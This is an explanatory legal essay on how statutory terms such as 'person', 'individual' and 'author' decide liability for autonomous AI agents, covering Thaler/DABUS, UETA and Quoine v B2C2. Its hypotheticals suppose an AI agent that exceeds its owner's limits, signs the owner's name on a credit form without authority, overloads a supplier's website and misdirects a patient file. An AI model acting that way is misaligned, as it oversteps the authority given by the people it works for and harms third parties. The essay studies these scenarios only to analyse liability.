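# How statutory definitions of "person" and "individual" shape accountability for autonomous AI agents

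## The words that decide who answers for an act

Most laws assign duties, rights and penalties to a "person", an "individual", an "agent", a "signer", or "whoever" does a certain thing. Legislators chose those words with human beings and their organisations in mind. AI agents are software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions with little or no human review. They now do much of what those laws cover, including placing orders, filling in forms, moving money and driving cars. Courts, agencies and legislatures have to decide what the words mean when software performed the act, and their decision often determines who is liable.

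Suppose the owner of a café tells an AI agent to keep the kitchen stocked. Overnight, while the owner is asleep, the agent orders forty cases of oat milk from a wholesaler and types the owner's name at the bottom of the wholesaler's credit form. To compare prices, it also sends so many requests to a second wholesaler's website that the ordering system there crashes. The shopping, at least, is realistic. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) cites a bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees.

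Three statutes bear on what happened that night, and a judge would start with a different question under each. Under a law on electronic contracts, the judge would ask whether the order counts as the café's. Under a law on signatures, the judge would ask whether any person meant to sign. Under a computer-crime law that punishes "whoever" damages a system, the judge would ask who did the damage and, usually, in what state of mind. The owner might have to pay for the oat milk, have an arguable defence on the credit form and face no charge over the website, even though one program did all of it on one instruction.

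### Who counts as a person

A legal person is a human being or an organisation that can legally hold rights, owe duties, sue and be sued. A natural person is a human being, so a company is a legal person but not a natural one. A statute that uses the word "person" alone may or may not cover companies. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby*, a dispute over employers' religious objections to insuring contraception, the Supreme Court (2014) acknowledged that the word sometimes includes companies and other artificial persons and sometimes means only natural persons.

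The Dictionary Act, first passed in 1871, defines common words for all federal statutes. Representative Poland said at the time that its purpose was "to avoid prolixity and tautology in drawing statutes". In the U.S. Code (2016), "person" and "whoever" include corporations, companies, firms, partnerships, associations, societies and joint stock companies, as well as individuals. A "signature" includes a mark if the person making it intended it as one. These definitions apply "unless the context indicates otherwise".

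Software is not on the Dictionary Act's list. In *Return Mail, Inc. v. United States Postal Service* (2019), six Supreme Court justices left very little room for adding to that list, even though it is introduced by the verb "include." The Postal Service wanted to challenge a patent on processing undeliverable mail through a procedure open to "a person" other than the patent's owner. The patent statutes do not define "person," so the majority turned to the Dictionary Act, found the federal government missing from the list, and presumed that Congress had meant to leave it out. Only an affirmative showing in the statute's text or context could overcome that presumption. The majority found no such showing in the patent laws, which use "person" at least eighteen times, sometimes plainly covering the government and sometimes plainly not.

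This is only an analogy for software, because the presumption about governments comes from its own line of decisions, going back to 1877. Still, the inference from the list applies fairly well to software. Software has a weaker claim to count as a "person" than the Postal Service, which could at least appear in court and pay compensation.

The list includes companies but not software because companies are organizations of people. The majority in *Hobby Lobby* described a corporation as "simply a form of organization used by human beings to achieve desired ends". It can act only through the people who own it, run it and work for it, and settled law fixes what those people owe and what they can claim. An AI agent is not a group of people. It has no shareholders, and no body of law connects its debts to anyone's assets. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues,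 2026) accepts that AI systems do not currently qualify as non-human legal persons. A legislature could still make software itself liable, as some scholars propose and as maritime law sometimes does with ships.

The Dictionary Act's exception for context can also exclude an entity that the Act lists as a "person". In *Rowland v. California Men's Colony* (1993), reproduced on FindLaw, an elected council of prison inmates wanted to sue over the end of free tobacco for inmates without funds. It requested a waiver of court fees under a statute that offers one to "a person who makes affidavit that he is unable to pay". An association is a "person" under the Dictionary Act, but five justices held that only a natural person qualifies for the waiver. They reasoned that poverty in the ordinary sense is a human condition, that an association cannot swear an oath, and that the threat of a perjury charge,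 which deters applicants from lying, does not work properly on an entity. The majority considered prosecuting whichever member signed the affidavit a second-best solution.

For software, the method in *Rowland* matters more than the result. The justices considered what the rule required of its subject, and then whether the subject could do it. A rule that depends on an oath, a fear of prosecution or an intention will fit a program poorly, even if a general definition of "person" might cover programs.

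The outcome of a new case is still hard to predict. Before *Hobby Lobby* reached the Supreme Court, five federal appeals courts had considered whether for-profit companies could claim religious freedom under the same statute. Barnet (2014), in *Hobby Lobby and the Dictionary Act*, counts three that analyzed the Dictionary Act and two that did not. Although Congress had listed corporations by name in the Act, those three courts disagreed. The Seventh and Tenth Circuits found that a company was a "person" for this purpose, and the Sixth found that it was not.

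### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

"Agent" causes more confusion than "person" because engineers and lawyers both use it for something that acts on someone else's behalf. Desai and Riedl (2026) explain in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that an agent in computer science perceives its surroundings and picks the action expected to score best against an objective. No one has to agree to anything for such an agent to be built and switched on.

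In law, an agency relationship exists only if two persons consent to it. The standard American statement of this rule is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. It is not a statute, but courts rely on it heavily. It defines agency as a fiduciary relationship (one that carries a duty of loyalty) between two persons, a principal and an agent. The principal shows assent to the agent acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents to do so.

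Agency matters to lawyers because of attribution, the legal step of treating an act, statement or state of mind as that of a particular person. Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025) explains that, through agency, the law treats what one person did as though another had done it. This attribution depends on authority. An agent has actual authority when the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed, that the principal wants the act done. An agent has apparent authority when an outsider reasonably believes that the agent has authority, and that belief traces back to something the principal did.

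DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* describes how a man called Arillotta used an e-mail address at Recovery Express to arrange to buy out-of-service railcars from CSX Transportation. He dismantled the railcars, took them away and paid $115,757.36 with a cheque that bounced. CSX sued Recovery Express. The court refused to attribute the purchase to the company, because an e-mail address alone gives nobody reason to think that its holder is authorised to buy railcars for the company. The judge remarked that otherwise a night watchman could commit a company to the same contracts as its president could.

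Vicarious liability is one person's liability for a wrong that another committed. The usual example, in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, is an employer's liability for torts (civil wrongs such as negligence) that employees commit within the scope of their employment. The employer is not vicariously liable for damage an employee causes outside that scope, on what is traditionally called a "frolic".

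In a comment to section 1.04, the Restatement's drafters wrote that a computer program cannot act as a principal or an agent, and added: "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." DeMott, who led the drafting as Reporter, explains that a program is not a person that can hold rights and owe obligations. The obstacle is not a lack of intelligence, since a minor who could not make a binding contract alone can make one for an adult principal, given a minimum of physical and mental ability. Desai and Riedl point to the lack of consent and to the threat of liability, which deters human agents from misconduct but has no effect on software. Adrian McCullagh of the University of Queensland reaches the same conclusion for British, Australian and American law. In the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), he calls "AI agent" a technological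 label and not an accurate legal description.

The café's AI agent is not the café's legal agent, and this mostly hurts the owner. DeMott classes the program with typewriters, calculators and fax machines. If it malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the user is in the same position as the user of any other faulty machine. The owner cannot argue, as an employer sometimes can about an employee, that the program was on a "frolic", pursuing its own purposes outside its job. American statutes on electronic transactions also treat such a program as a tool, although they call it an "electronic agent".

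Replacing a human agent with software removes one of the people who could pay for a loss. Riedl and Desai imagine a principal who allows $100 for an overnight delivery and a human agent who spends $150. If the agent had no authority to spend the extra $50, the agent owes it. When software overspends, the user, the seller or whoever supplied the program has to bear the $50.

Some scholars think the drafters got this wrong, or at least moved too fast. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) reports an apparent consensus behind the comment but finds its support rather thin, noting that the comment cites a single article, omits earlier opposing work, and leaves room for a different rule later with the words "at present". John Fischer argued in 1997 that a principal who uses a computer as it would use a human agent should get the same legal treatment. Matthew Scherer has added that agency law already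 copes with agents who exercise discretion and sometimes defy their instructions, which fairly describes current AI agents.

Simon Chesterman replies, persuasively, that a principal does not answer for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority. If courts called software an agent, they could therefore release the user when the software did something nobody had asked for, and the only party left to blame would be a program with no assets.

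### What a definition does, and what happens when software falls outside it

A word such as "person" can serve three purposes in a statute. It can identify who owes a duty, as "whoever" does in a criminal law. It can identify who gets a protection or a benefit, as it did for the inmates' council and the Postal Service. It can also identify whose act has legal effect. For example, an affidavit requires somebody who can swear to it, and a mark is a signature only if the person making it meant it as one.

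Excluding software from the definition of "person" or "individual" affects different people depending on what the term does in the statute. When the term determines who receives a benefit, the program loses nothing it could use, but a person hoping to claim something through it may lose a good deal. When the term determines whose act counts, an act has no effect unless it is attributed to a person. If the signature on the café's credit form is not legally the owner's, it is nobody's, and the wholesaler has shipped on credit without a signed agreement.

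Duties are the difficult part, because excluding programs from the definition of "person" can produce opposite results. A court may hold the human or company using the program to the duty, which is easy enough when the duty does not depend on anybody's state of mind. But some rules punish only "whoever intentionally damages a computer". Suppose a program buying oat milk for its owner crashes a wholesaler's ordering system. The program does not count as "whoever", the owner only wanted oat milk, and the developer had never heard of the wholesaler. If neither the owner nor the developer intended the damage, the rule applies to nobody, although its drafters had this sort of harm in mind.

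That is a responsibility gap, a situation that a rule is meant to cover but in which nobody fits the rule's description of who is responsible. The phrase goes back to *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which addressed a broader problem. Matthias argued that makers and operators of learning machines cannot in principle predict what the machines will do, and so cannot fairly bear moral responsibility or legal liability for it. DeMott's fax machine suggests that unpredictability is not enough to open a gap in the law. If a rule charges the user with the machine's output regardless of foresight, the user is responsible even for output that nobody could predict. The gap opens when a rule requires fault, intent or a particular role, and no person meets that requirement.

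Victims can also go without a remedy even when someone is clearly responsible. McCullagh considers AI systems that an outsider has hacked or hijacked. Developers and deployers are ordinarily liable only if their own conduct added to the risk, for instance through poor security. The hacker is liable in theory, but that is little help to the victim if nobody can find the hacker.

Few statutes specify how these words apply to software, so courts and agencies must choose a reading, called an interpretive default. In *Return Mail*, which concerned a different subject, the court started with a presumption about who the word excludes and required the party seeking inclusion to find evidence in the statute. For software, the choice of default determines who bears the loss when the statute doesn't address the question. Users bear it if courts presume that software is its user's tool, while the people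 harmed bear it if courts presume that no person performed the act.

A legislature can replace the default without making software a person. California and New York have both passed laws on the most advanced AI models. Kolt and colleagues note that these laws refer to model conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if "committed by a human". This wording covers what the model does, but the legal duties stay with the companies that develop it.

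## Thaler v. Vidal and the reading of "individual" as a human being

In July 2019 Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied for two American patents, one for a "Neural Flame" and the other for a "Fractal Container". He named DABUS, software he had developed and ran, as the sole inventor on both. As the Federal Circuit recounted in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), he claimed no part in conceiving either invention. In the field for the inventor's last name, he wrote that artificial intelligence had generated the invention.

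An inventor must normally submit an oath or declaration. DABUS could not, so Thaler submitted a substitute statement, which the Eastern District of Virginia quoted in *Thaler v. Iancu* (2021). It described the inventor as "under legal incapacity" and having "no legal personality". Thaler also filed a document assigning all of DABUS's rights as an inventor to himself, although by his own account DABUS could not hold rights.

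The United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) did not dispute Thaler's account, so nobody tested whether DABUS had invented anything. The agency found that neither application named a valid inventor and treated both as incomplete. The trial court agreed, and Thaler appealed to the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from across the country.

### From "inventor" to "individual" to human being

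Judge Stark, writing for all three judges, saw no need to consider the nature of invention or the rights of AI systems, because Congress had defined "inventor". Since 2011 the Patent Act has defined an inventor as "the individual", or the individuals together, who invented or discovered the subject matter of the invention. Congress did not define "individual", so the judges took its ordinary meaning from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), a case about torture.

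According to Willamette Law Online's summary of *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), Palestinian Authority intelligence officers arrested Azzam Rahim, a US citizen, while he was visiting the West Bank in 1995. They imprisoned him, tortured him and eventually killed him. Asid Mohamad, acting for Rahim's estate, and others sued the Palestinian Authority under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which allows a claim against "an individual" who commits torture or extrajudicial killing under the authority of a foreign nation.

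The U.S. Supreme Court held that "individual" covers only natural persons, so the claim against the Authority failed. The Court observed that people who say "the individual went to the store" mean a human being. The Dictionary Act supports this reading, since it lists companies and other bodies "as well as individuals". The Court also found support in the sentence that creates the liability, which uses "individual" once for the perpetrator and four times for the victim of torture, who can only be a human being. Congress may use the word more broadly, but it has to give some indication that it is doing so.

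Justice Breyer joined the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion with the qualification that "individual" can, as a matter of language, include corporations and other entities, and he relied on the legislative history to settle the case. His doubt was about organisations, and it offers at best weak support for reading the word to include software.

In Thaler v. Vidal, the Federal Circuit found no sign that Congress meant "individual" to include anything other than a human being, and two parts of the Patent Act supported that reading. The Act refers to an inventor as "himself or herself" and never as "itself". It also requires inventors, unless they are dead, incapacitated or unavailable, to state that they believe themselves to be the original inventor. The judges did not decide whether an AI system can form beliefs, but they noted that nothing in the record showed that one can, and that Thaler had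 made the statements himself.

The oath is a stronger point than the pronouns, because a Congress that had never thought about inventing machines would have written "himself or herself" anyway. The statute requires the inventor to swear an oath, which DABUS could not do, much as the inmates' council in *Rowland* could not swear to its own poverty.

Thaler replied that the Patent Act elsewhere uses "whoever", a word broad enough to include companies. "Whoever invents or discovers" something new and useful may obtain a patent, and "whoever" makes or sells a patented invention without permission infringes it. The judges answered that the first provision is subject to the rest of the Act, including the definition of an inventor. They also said that non-humans' ability to infringe a patent does not show whether they can invent.

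Thaler also argued that patents on AI-generated inventions would encourage innovation and public disclosure, but the Federal Circuit called this speculative and declined to put the statute's purpose above its text. South Africa had granted patents with DABUS as the inventor, but its patent office was not interpreting the U.S. Patent Act. The court expressly left open whether inventions made by people with the help of AI can be patented. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case in 2023.

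### The owner of the cow and the calf

Thaler lost in Britain too, although the Patents Act 1977 defines an inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention, without using "individual". In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), the UK Supreme Court unanimously held that the deviser must be a natural person. Lord Kitchin based his judgment on the scheme of the Act, under which a patent may be granted to the inventor, to someone with a better right to the invention (typically the inventor's employer), or to a successor of either, "and to no other person". A company can therefore own a patent, but it must trace its claim to a human inventor.

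Thaler also argued, more interestingly for AI agents, that he owned whatever DABUS produced because he owned DABUS. He relied on accession, the doctrine under which the owner of a cow also owns its calf. Lord Kitchin replied that accession concerns tangible property produced by other tangible property, whereas DABUS had produced ideas for devices and descriptions of how to build them. He saw "no principled basis" for extending the doctrine to them. Thaler also could not claim through an inventor, because DABUS was not one.

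One Court of Appeal judge, Lord Justice Birss, would have let the applications proceed. He agreed that a machine cannot be an inventor, but thought it enough that Thaler had honestly stated who he believed the inventor was and why he claimed the patents. The UK Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that an applicant can make a genuine mistake about which person devised an invention, but that Thaler had made no mistake about the facts and had not named a person.

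Lord Kitchin added that Thaler had never claimed that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as "a highly sophisticated tool". If he had, the outcome "might well have been different". The British patent office, like the American one, had taken his account of the facts as given.

### "Author" in copyright law

In May 2019 Thaler also applied to register the copyright in a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", listing another of his systems, the Creativity Machine, as its author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused. The Copyright Act does not define "author", so in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) the D.C. Circuit had to interpret the word from the rest of the statute.

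The judges examined what the Copyright Act assumes about authors. An author owns the copyright as soon as the work exists, so an author must be able to hold property. Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus seventy years, and some rights pass on death to a surviving spouse, children or grandchildren. Transferring copyright requires the owner's signature. Joint authors must intend to merge their contributions, but machines, the judges wrote, "lack minds and do not intend anything". The Act treats machines as tools that somebody owns and repairs.

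The judges admitted that no single item on this list decides the matter. Many authors have no children, and nineteenth-century copyright protected books by married women even though the law forbade those women to own the copyrights. The argument depends on all the items taken together, which makes it less tidy than the one in *Vidal*, but it is still convincing.

The judges also relied on history. The Copyright Office had adopted its human-authorship rule in 1973, three years before Congress passed the current Act. A commission Congress set up to study the subject reported in 1978 that a computer, like a camera or a typewriter, is an "inert instrument" that does only what someone directs it to do. The court used this description as evidence of what Congress meant by "author" in 1976, and it is better suited to that purpose than to AI agents in 2026, which it describes poorly.

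Thaler tried to build on the fact that companies can be authors. When an employee creates something at work, the employer "is considered the author", and Thaler argued that the Creativity Machine was his employee. The judges relied heavily on the word "considered". The clause is a deeming provision, which means it treats the employer as if it were the author of a work that a human being first created. Without a human creator, there is no authorship to pass to the employer.

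Thaler finally argued that he was the author himself because he had built and used the machine. The D.C. Circuit refused to consider this argument because he had waived it before the Copyright Office. When he asked the Supreme Court to take the case, the Department of Justice replied in its *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2026) that the ruling was right and conflicted with no other appeals court's. *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that the Court turned Thaler down without comment on March 2, 2026. The D.C. Circuit's ruling therefore stands, but *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) notes that the justices remain free to take up human authorship in a later case.

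### How much a human inventor has to do

The USPTO has given two different answers about how much of the inventing applicants can leave to their software. Most applicants want to know this, and few want to name the software as the inventor.

Under the USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024), the test was whether a natural person had made a "significant contribution" to the invention. The guidance applied the *Pannu* factors, which courts use to decide whether several people are joint inventors. The law firm Foley's *USPTO Updates Guidance on Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions* describes this as treating the AI as an unnamed joint inventor.

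On November 28, 2025, the USPTO withdrew that guidance entirely. Its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) applies the *Pannu* factors only between human beings. When one person works with an AI system, examiners ask whether that person conceived the invention by forming a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". A general goal or research plan is not enough. The guidance treats the AI system as an instrument, like laboratory equipment or a research database, even if it generates ideas. Examiners should reject any application that lists an AI system as an inventor, and an applicant cannot claim priority from a foreign application whose only named inventor is an AI tool.

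Commentators disagree about how much changed. Garg and Chagoya Cortés (2026), in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*, call the guidance a significant policy shift. Rich and Borella (2025) see it as a new administration's interpretation of the same court decisions, with examiners encouraged to be more flexible and grant more patents.

The agency generally presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors, so an examiner who sees a human name will seldom have reason to ask what the software did. In practice, this presumption probably matters more than the new test, which looks harder for a lone inventor because it requires a complete idea of the invention, where a significant contribution used to be enough.

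### When the statute imposes a duty

These decisions all denied Thaler a benefit, namely exclusive rights over a container, a light beacon and a picture. That harmed only him, unless he was right that granting such rights would encourage innovation. An applicant who did conceive the invention can avoid the problem by naming themselves as the inventor, and has every reason to do so.

Thaler said that his machine had invented autonomously, without human involvement. The patent offices could accept this account without checking it because it harmed only his own case. A company sued for damages would have an incentive to say the same about its machine, but a court would have to check that account because it would defeat someone else's claim.

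The Thaler decisions do little to help that court choose a defendant. The D.C. Circuit said that the author of a work made with AI must be the person who "created, operated, or used" the system. A commentary on Wolters Kluwer's copyright blog, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, observes that the human-authorship rule therefore has little practical effect, because an applicant can nominally list one of those people as the author. Those people can also settle by contract which of them owns the copyright. If the system injures a stranger, they will blame one another, and the stranger has no contract with any of them.

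A defendant might cite Lord Kitchin's answer about the cow and the calf to argue that owning a machine does not make its acts the owner's, but it would be weak support, because he was deciding who may claim a patent under a closed list of entitlements and did not discuss liability. His judgment does mean that ownership alone is not a general rule of attribution. A claimant would need another basis, such as showing that the defendant used the software as a tool. The law firm Baker McKenzie, relying on agency, tort and contract law and on recent legislation, expects courts generally to look to the people and companies behind an AI agent.

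The wording of a statute can still block that route, as *Mohamad* shows. The Act in that case imposed liability on an "individual", which the justices read to mean a human being, so Rahim's relatives could not use it to sue the Palestinian Authority. They could still sue the officers under the Act if they could identify them and bring them before an American court. The Federal Circuit later applied the same reading to patent law, where it disadvantaged only Thaler. Nothing in the Federal Circuit's reasoning prevents a court from applying that reading to another statute about harm.

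Suppose a law lets patients sue "an individual who discloses" their medical records without consent. A clinic's AI agent, clearing a backlog of referrals overnight, e-mails a patient's file to the wrong address. Neither the agent nor the clinic is an individual. The receptionist who switched the agent on is an individual, but has not disclosed anything in the ordinary sense of the word. The patient could have sued a human clerk who sent the same e-mail, but here there is probably nobody to sue under this law, though the patient may have a negligence claim against the clinic.

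The Patent Act avoids this problem because Congress used "individual" to define an inventor but "whoever" to define an infringer. If a manufacturer's AI agent redesigns a bracket and sends the file to the factory's printers, the new bracket may be covered by a competitor's patent. The manufacturer counts as "whoever" made the bracket, and direct infringement does not depend on intent. The competitor can therefore sue the manufacturer without finding out whether a human looked at the design. If Congress had written "an individual who makes" the invention, the competitor would have to find a human who made the bracket, and there might not be one.

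## Contracts made by software and the case of B2C2 v Quoine

When a court refuses to treat a machine as an inventor, the machine's owner does not get a patent. But a contract involves another party, who may have shipped goods or relied on insurance because of what a machine did. As early as 1972, American judges had to decide who was responsible to that other party in a case about a lapsed car insurance policy.

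In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (1972), the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit described how a computer reinstated a lapsed insurance policy. Alfred Bockhorst, of Kansas, had stopped paying his premiums to State Farm, and his cover ended in August 1969. At about 12:45 a.m. on October 4, he had an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a cheque for six months' premium, then went to see State Farm's local agent, Richard Dame, and told him about the accident. Dame forwarded the cheque to the regional office without mentioning the accident or when he had received the payment. Without either fact, the company's computer reinstated the policy from 12:01 a.m. on October 4, about 44 minutes before the accident.

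State Farm mailed the notice on October 10. By then its adjuster had investigated the accident and its claims superintendent thought Bockhorst was not covered, but nobody told Bockhorst until November 18. State Farm asked a court to declare that it owed nothing. Under Kansas law, a party waives a right only by giving it up intentionally and with full knowledge of the facts. State Farm argued that a computer's automatic operation could not meet that test.

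The judges disagreed. In their view, State Farm was responsible for what every part of the company knew and did, and they wrote that "[i]f the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault". They treated what the claims staff knew and what the computer sent out, taken together, as State Farm's own intentional decision to cover the accident.

That remark fit the computer in the case. The judges believed that a computer works only on the information and directions its human programmers supply, and State Farm conceded that the payment would never have gone into the machine if Dame had mentioned the accident. The judges could trace the whole error to an employee's oversight. *Bockhorst* is good authority against a company that tries to disown its computer's output, but weaker where no employee made a mistake.

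### What UETA and E-SIGN settle

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts statutes for states to enact, approved the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA) in 1999, partly to remove doubts about contracts that nobody had read. According to the law firm Proskauer, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have enacted it. Congress passed a federal counterpart, the E-SIGN Act, in 2000, but UETA generally takes precedence in states that have enacted it. New York's statute does not mention electronic agents, and Proskauer suggests that a court there might follow the E-SIGN rule on them.

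UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means used independently to start an action or respond to electronic records, "without review or action by an individual". E-SIGN's definition is almost the same but adds "at the time of the action or response", so a program still qualifies if its owner reviews its orders the next morning.

The word "individual", which kept Thaler's machine from being named as an inventor in patent law, also appears in UETA's definition of an electronic agent, a program that acts without an individual's involvement. An AI agent that shops overnight fits this definition, but that does not make it a party to a transaction. Under UETA, a "transaction" takes place between two or more "persons", a word that covers individuals, companies, public bodies and "any other legal or commercial entity". The official comments describe an electronic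 agent as a machine, "limited to a tool function".

Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached. An electronic agent can also form a contract with an individual, as a bookseller's website does when a customer orders a book. The drafters wanted to defeat the argument that no contract exists because no human intended one at that moment. In their view, the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine".

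This explanation works well when one company both sets up and uses the machine, like the carmaker in the drafters' example, whose computer sends orders to a supplier. Proskauer points out that the programmer and the user of an AI tool are often different people with different aims. A developer could build a shopping tool that favours a partner's shop even when the partner charges more. The intention behind the programming then differs from the intention behind the use, and section 14 does not establish which one prevails.

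Section 14 establishes that a contract can exist, but somebody still has to be bound by it. Under section 9, an electronic record or signature belongs to a person if it was "the act of the person". The drafters' comment extends a person's acts to those of the person's electronic agent, so that nobody ascribes a record to a machine instead of to "the person operating or programing the machine". (Whether anyone meant to sign is a separate matter.)

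The comment gives three examples of orders that count as a person's act: the person types their own name on an emailed purchase order, an employee types the person's name "pursuant to authority", and a computer issues the order after receiving stock figures within the limits set for it. Everything went as planned in all three, and the comment gives no example of an employee who exceeded their authority or a computer that ordered something its owner had ruled out.

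Suppose the café owner told the AI agent to spend no more than $300 and it ordered $900 of oat milk. If the agent is simply a tool, the order is the owner's. If a court instead borrowed from the law of human agents, the wholesaler could hold the owner to the order only by showing that the AI agent had apparent authority.

The drafters leaned towards the tool view. They wrote that, as a general rule, whoever employs a tool is responsible for its results, and in their introduction that the actions of electronic agents "will bind the user of the machine". But the same introduction said they were leaving attribution to law outside the Act. The two statements are easy to reconcile when the user wanted the order, but they conflict when the user had forbidden it, because the first would still bind the user and the second would leave the question to other law.

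E-SIGN is even less specific. It forbids denying a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent took part in making it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act does not define attribution, and Baker McKenzie reads the clause as leaving courts to decide when it is appropriate. Proskauer looks to the terms of service and ordinary contract law.

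The tool view will probably prevail for everyday purchases. The customer chose the software and set the $300 limit in a chat window, while the wholesaler sees a normal order from a regular customer and cannot know about the limit. The customer may also find it hard to pass the loss to the software's developer. Proskauer found that the terms for early AI devices generally disclaimed responsibility for what the products did and required users to compensate the developer for claims arising from their use.

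The drafters wrote the Act for programs that operate only within their preset programming, but thought it conceivable that electronic agents would act "autonomously, and not just automatically" within the Act's useful life. They quoted a 1996 article by Allen and Widdison about computers that learn from experience and devise new instructions for themselves. If such agents were developed, the drafters wrote, courts could interpret "electronic agent" accordingly.

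The drafters did not say how courts should read the definition. A court could read it broadly and keep treating learning software as a tool, or it could decide that the tool rule no longer applies, because the drafters justified that rule by saying that a tool has "no independent volition of its own". The broad reading is more convincing because the Act's definition depends on the absence of human review, not on how the program works. Under the other reading, a seller who had shipped the goods would also have no buyer to bill.

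### One hundred cases instead of ten

Under section 10(2) of UETA, an individual who makes an error while dealing with another person's electronic agent can undo the order if the agent offered no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have used them or benefited from them. The parties cannot contract out of this rule.

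A café owner who wants ten cases of oat milk but types 100 into the wholesaler's website could use this right, as long as the site showed no confirmation page and the owner has not used any of the surplus. If the owner instead asks an AI agent for ten cases and the agent orders 100, the error is the agent's. In their comment, the drafters limited the right to "human error on the part of an individual". They classed an electronic agent's own error as a "system error", for which the buyer needs some other rule.

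In an even closer example from the drafters, a buyer orders 100 widgets, but the buyer's own computer system changes the order to 1,000. The drafters called this a "change", not an "error", and section 10(2) covers only errors.

Some commentators are more optimistic. Stern and Greenwood's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* discusses a shopping agent that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. It reads section 10(2) as letting the user reverse a purchase if the shopping agent provided no way to prevent or correct the error. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* takes a similar view, adding that this applies "even if the user made the error". The "even if" is mistaken, because the text of section 10(2) gives this right only if the user made the error.

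A narrower version of their argument might work. If a shopping agent belongs to the company that provides it, a customer who mistypes an instruction to it has made a human error while dealing with another person's electronic agent. But the customer wants to cancel a contract with the shop, and to do that under section 10(2) would have to treat the agent as the provider's when explaining the error and as the customer's own when explaining who placed the order. A café that trades as a company faces another obstacle, because section 10(2) gives the right to an "individual", and UETA's definition of "person" lists individuals and corporations separately.

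The owner has two other routes. One, under section 10(1), applies if the café and the wholesaler had agreed on a security procedure, such as requiring a code for orders above fifty cases. If the café followed the procedure but the wholesaler shipped without checking for the code, the café can avoid the order, provided the check would have caught the mistake. Few small buyers will have agreed on such a procedure.

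Otherwise, under section 10(3), the owner must rely on the general law of mistake. Stern and Greenwood set out the usual American test, from section 153 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts. The buyer must have been wrong about a basic assumption behind the contract and suffered materially as a result, and must not bear the risk of that mistake. In addition, either the seller must have known or had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable.

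The owner's claim of mistake may fail because the owner took the risk of error by letting software do the ordering. Stern and Greenwood ask whether AI agents are now so well known for departing from instructions that customers accept the risk by using them. It may be just as hard to show that the seller knew of the mistake. A sales clerk who had sold this café ten cases every fortnight would have wondered about an order for 100, but the wholesaler's system accepted the order at three in the morning and no clerk saw it. Separate rules on consumer payments may help some buyers get money back from a bank, but they do not decide whether the contract stands.

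### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to apply the law of mistake to contracts with software on both sides. The trades took place on a cryptocurrency exchange that Quoine ran. Quoine was also the exchange's main market-maker, a trader that keeps offering both to buy and to sell so that others have someone to trade with. Its chief technical officer estimated that it made around 98 per cent of the market-making trades. A program called Quoter collected prices from other exchanges and used them to set Quoine's orders.

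B2C2, an English company, traded on the exchange through software that its director, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost alone. The software calculated B2C2's prices from the twenty best orders on the exchange. It would have stopped working if there were too few orders, so Boonen gave it a fallback "deep price" of 10 bitcoin per ether for selling ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. The market rate in April 2017 was about 0.04 bitcoin. Boonen had started with a much higher deep price and lowered it to 50 before settling on 10.

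On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update Quoter. Quoter could no longer get outside prices, so it stopped placing new orders to trade between ether and bitcoin. No warning appeared, because the setting for such messages was off. By April 19, hardly any of the existing orders were left.

Two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. Because there were so few orders on the platform, its software flagged them as possibly unable to repay and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was soon B2C2's deep price. In thirteen trades around midnight, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin. At the usual rate, it would have received a little over 12 bitcoin. The platform paid out about 3,000 bitcoin on behalf of Pulsar, which had about 13.5 in its account.

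At 6:15 the next morning Boonen e-mailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades and reversed the transfers without B2C2's consent. B2C2 sued for breach of contract, because Quoine's terms described a filled order as "irreversible". A risk statement on Quoine's website reserved a right to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the judges held that it had never become part of the contract. Quoine's main remaining argument was that the trades were invalid because Pulsar and Tomita had bought by mistake.

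B2C2 won at trial and, by four judges to one, on appeal. All five judges accepted that the two programs had made contracts. Neither side knew in advance that the trades would happen or on what terms, but both had chosen to trade through programs and accept what the programs did within their settings. The majority compared this with a car park's ticket machine, whose owner makes an offer by presenting it as ready to take money. They applied ordinary contract law and reached much the same result as section 14 of UETA.

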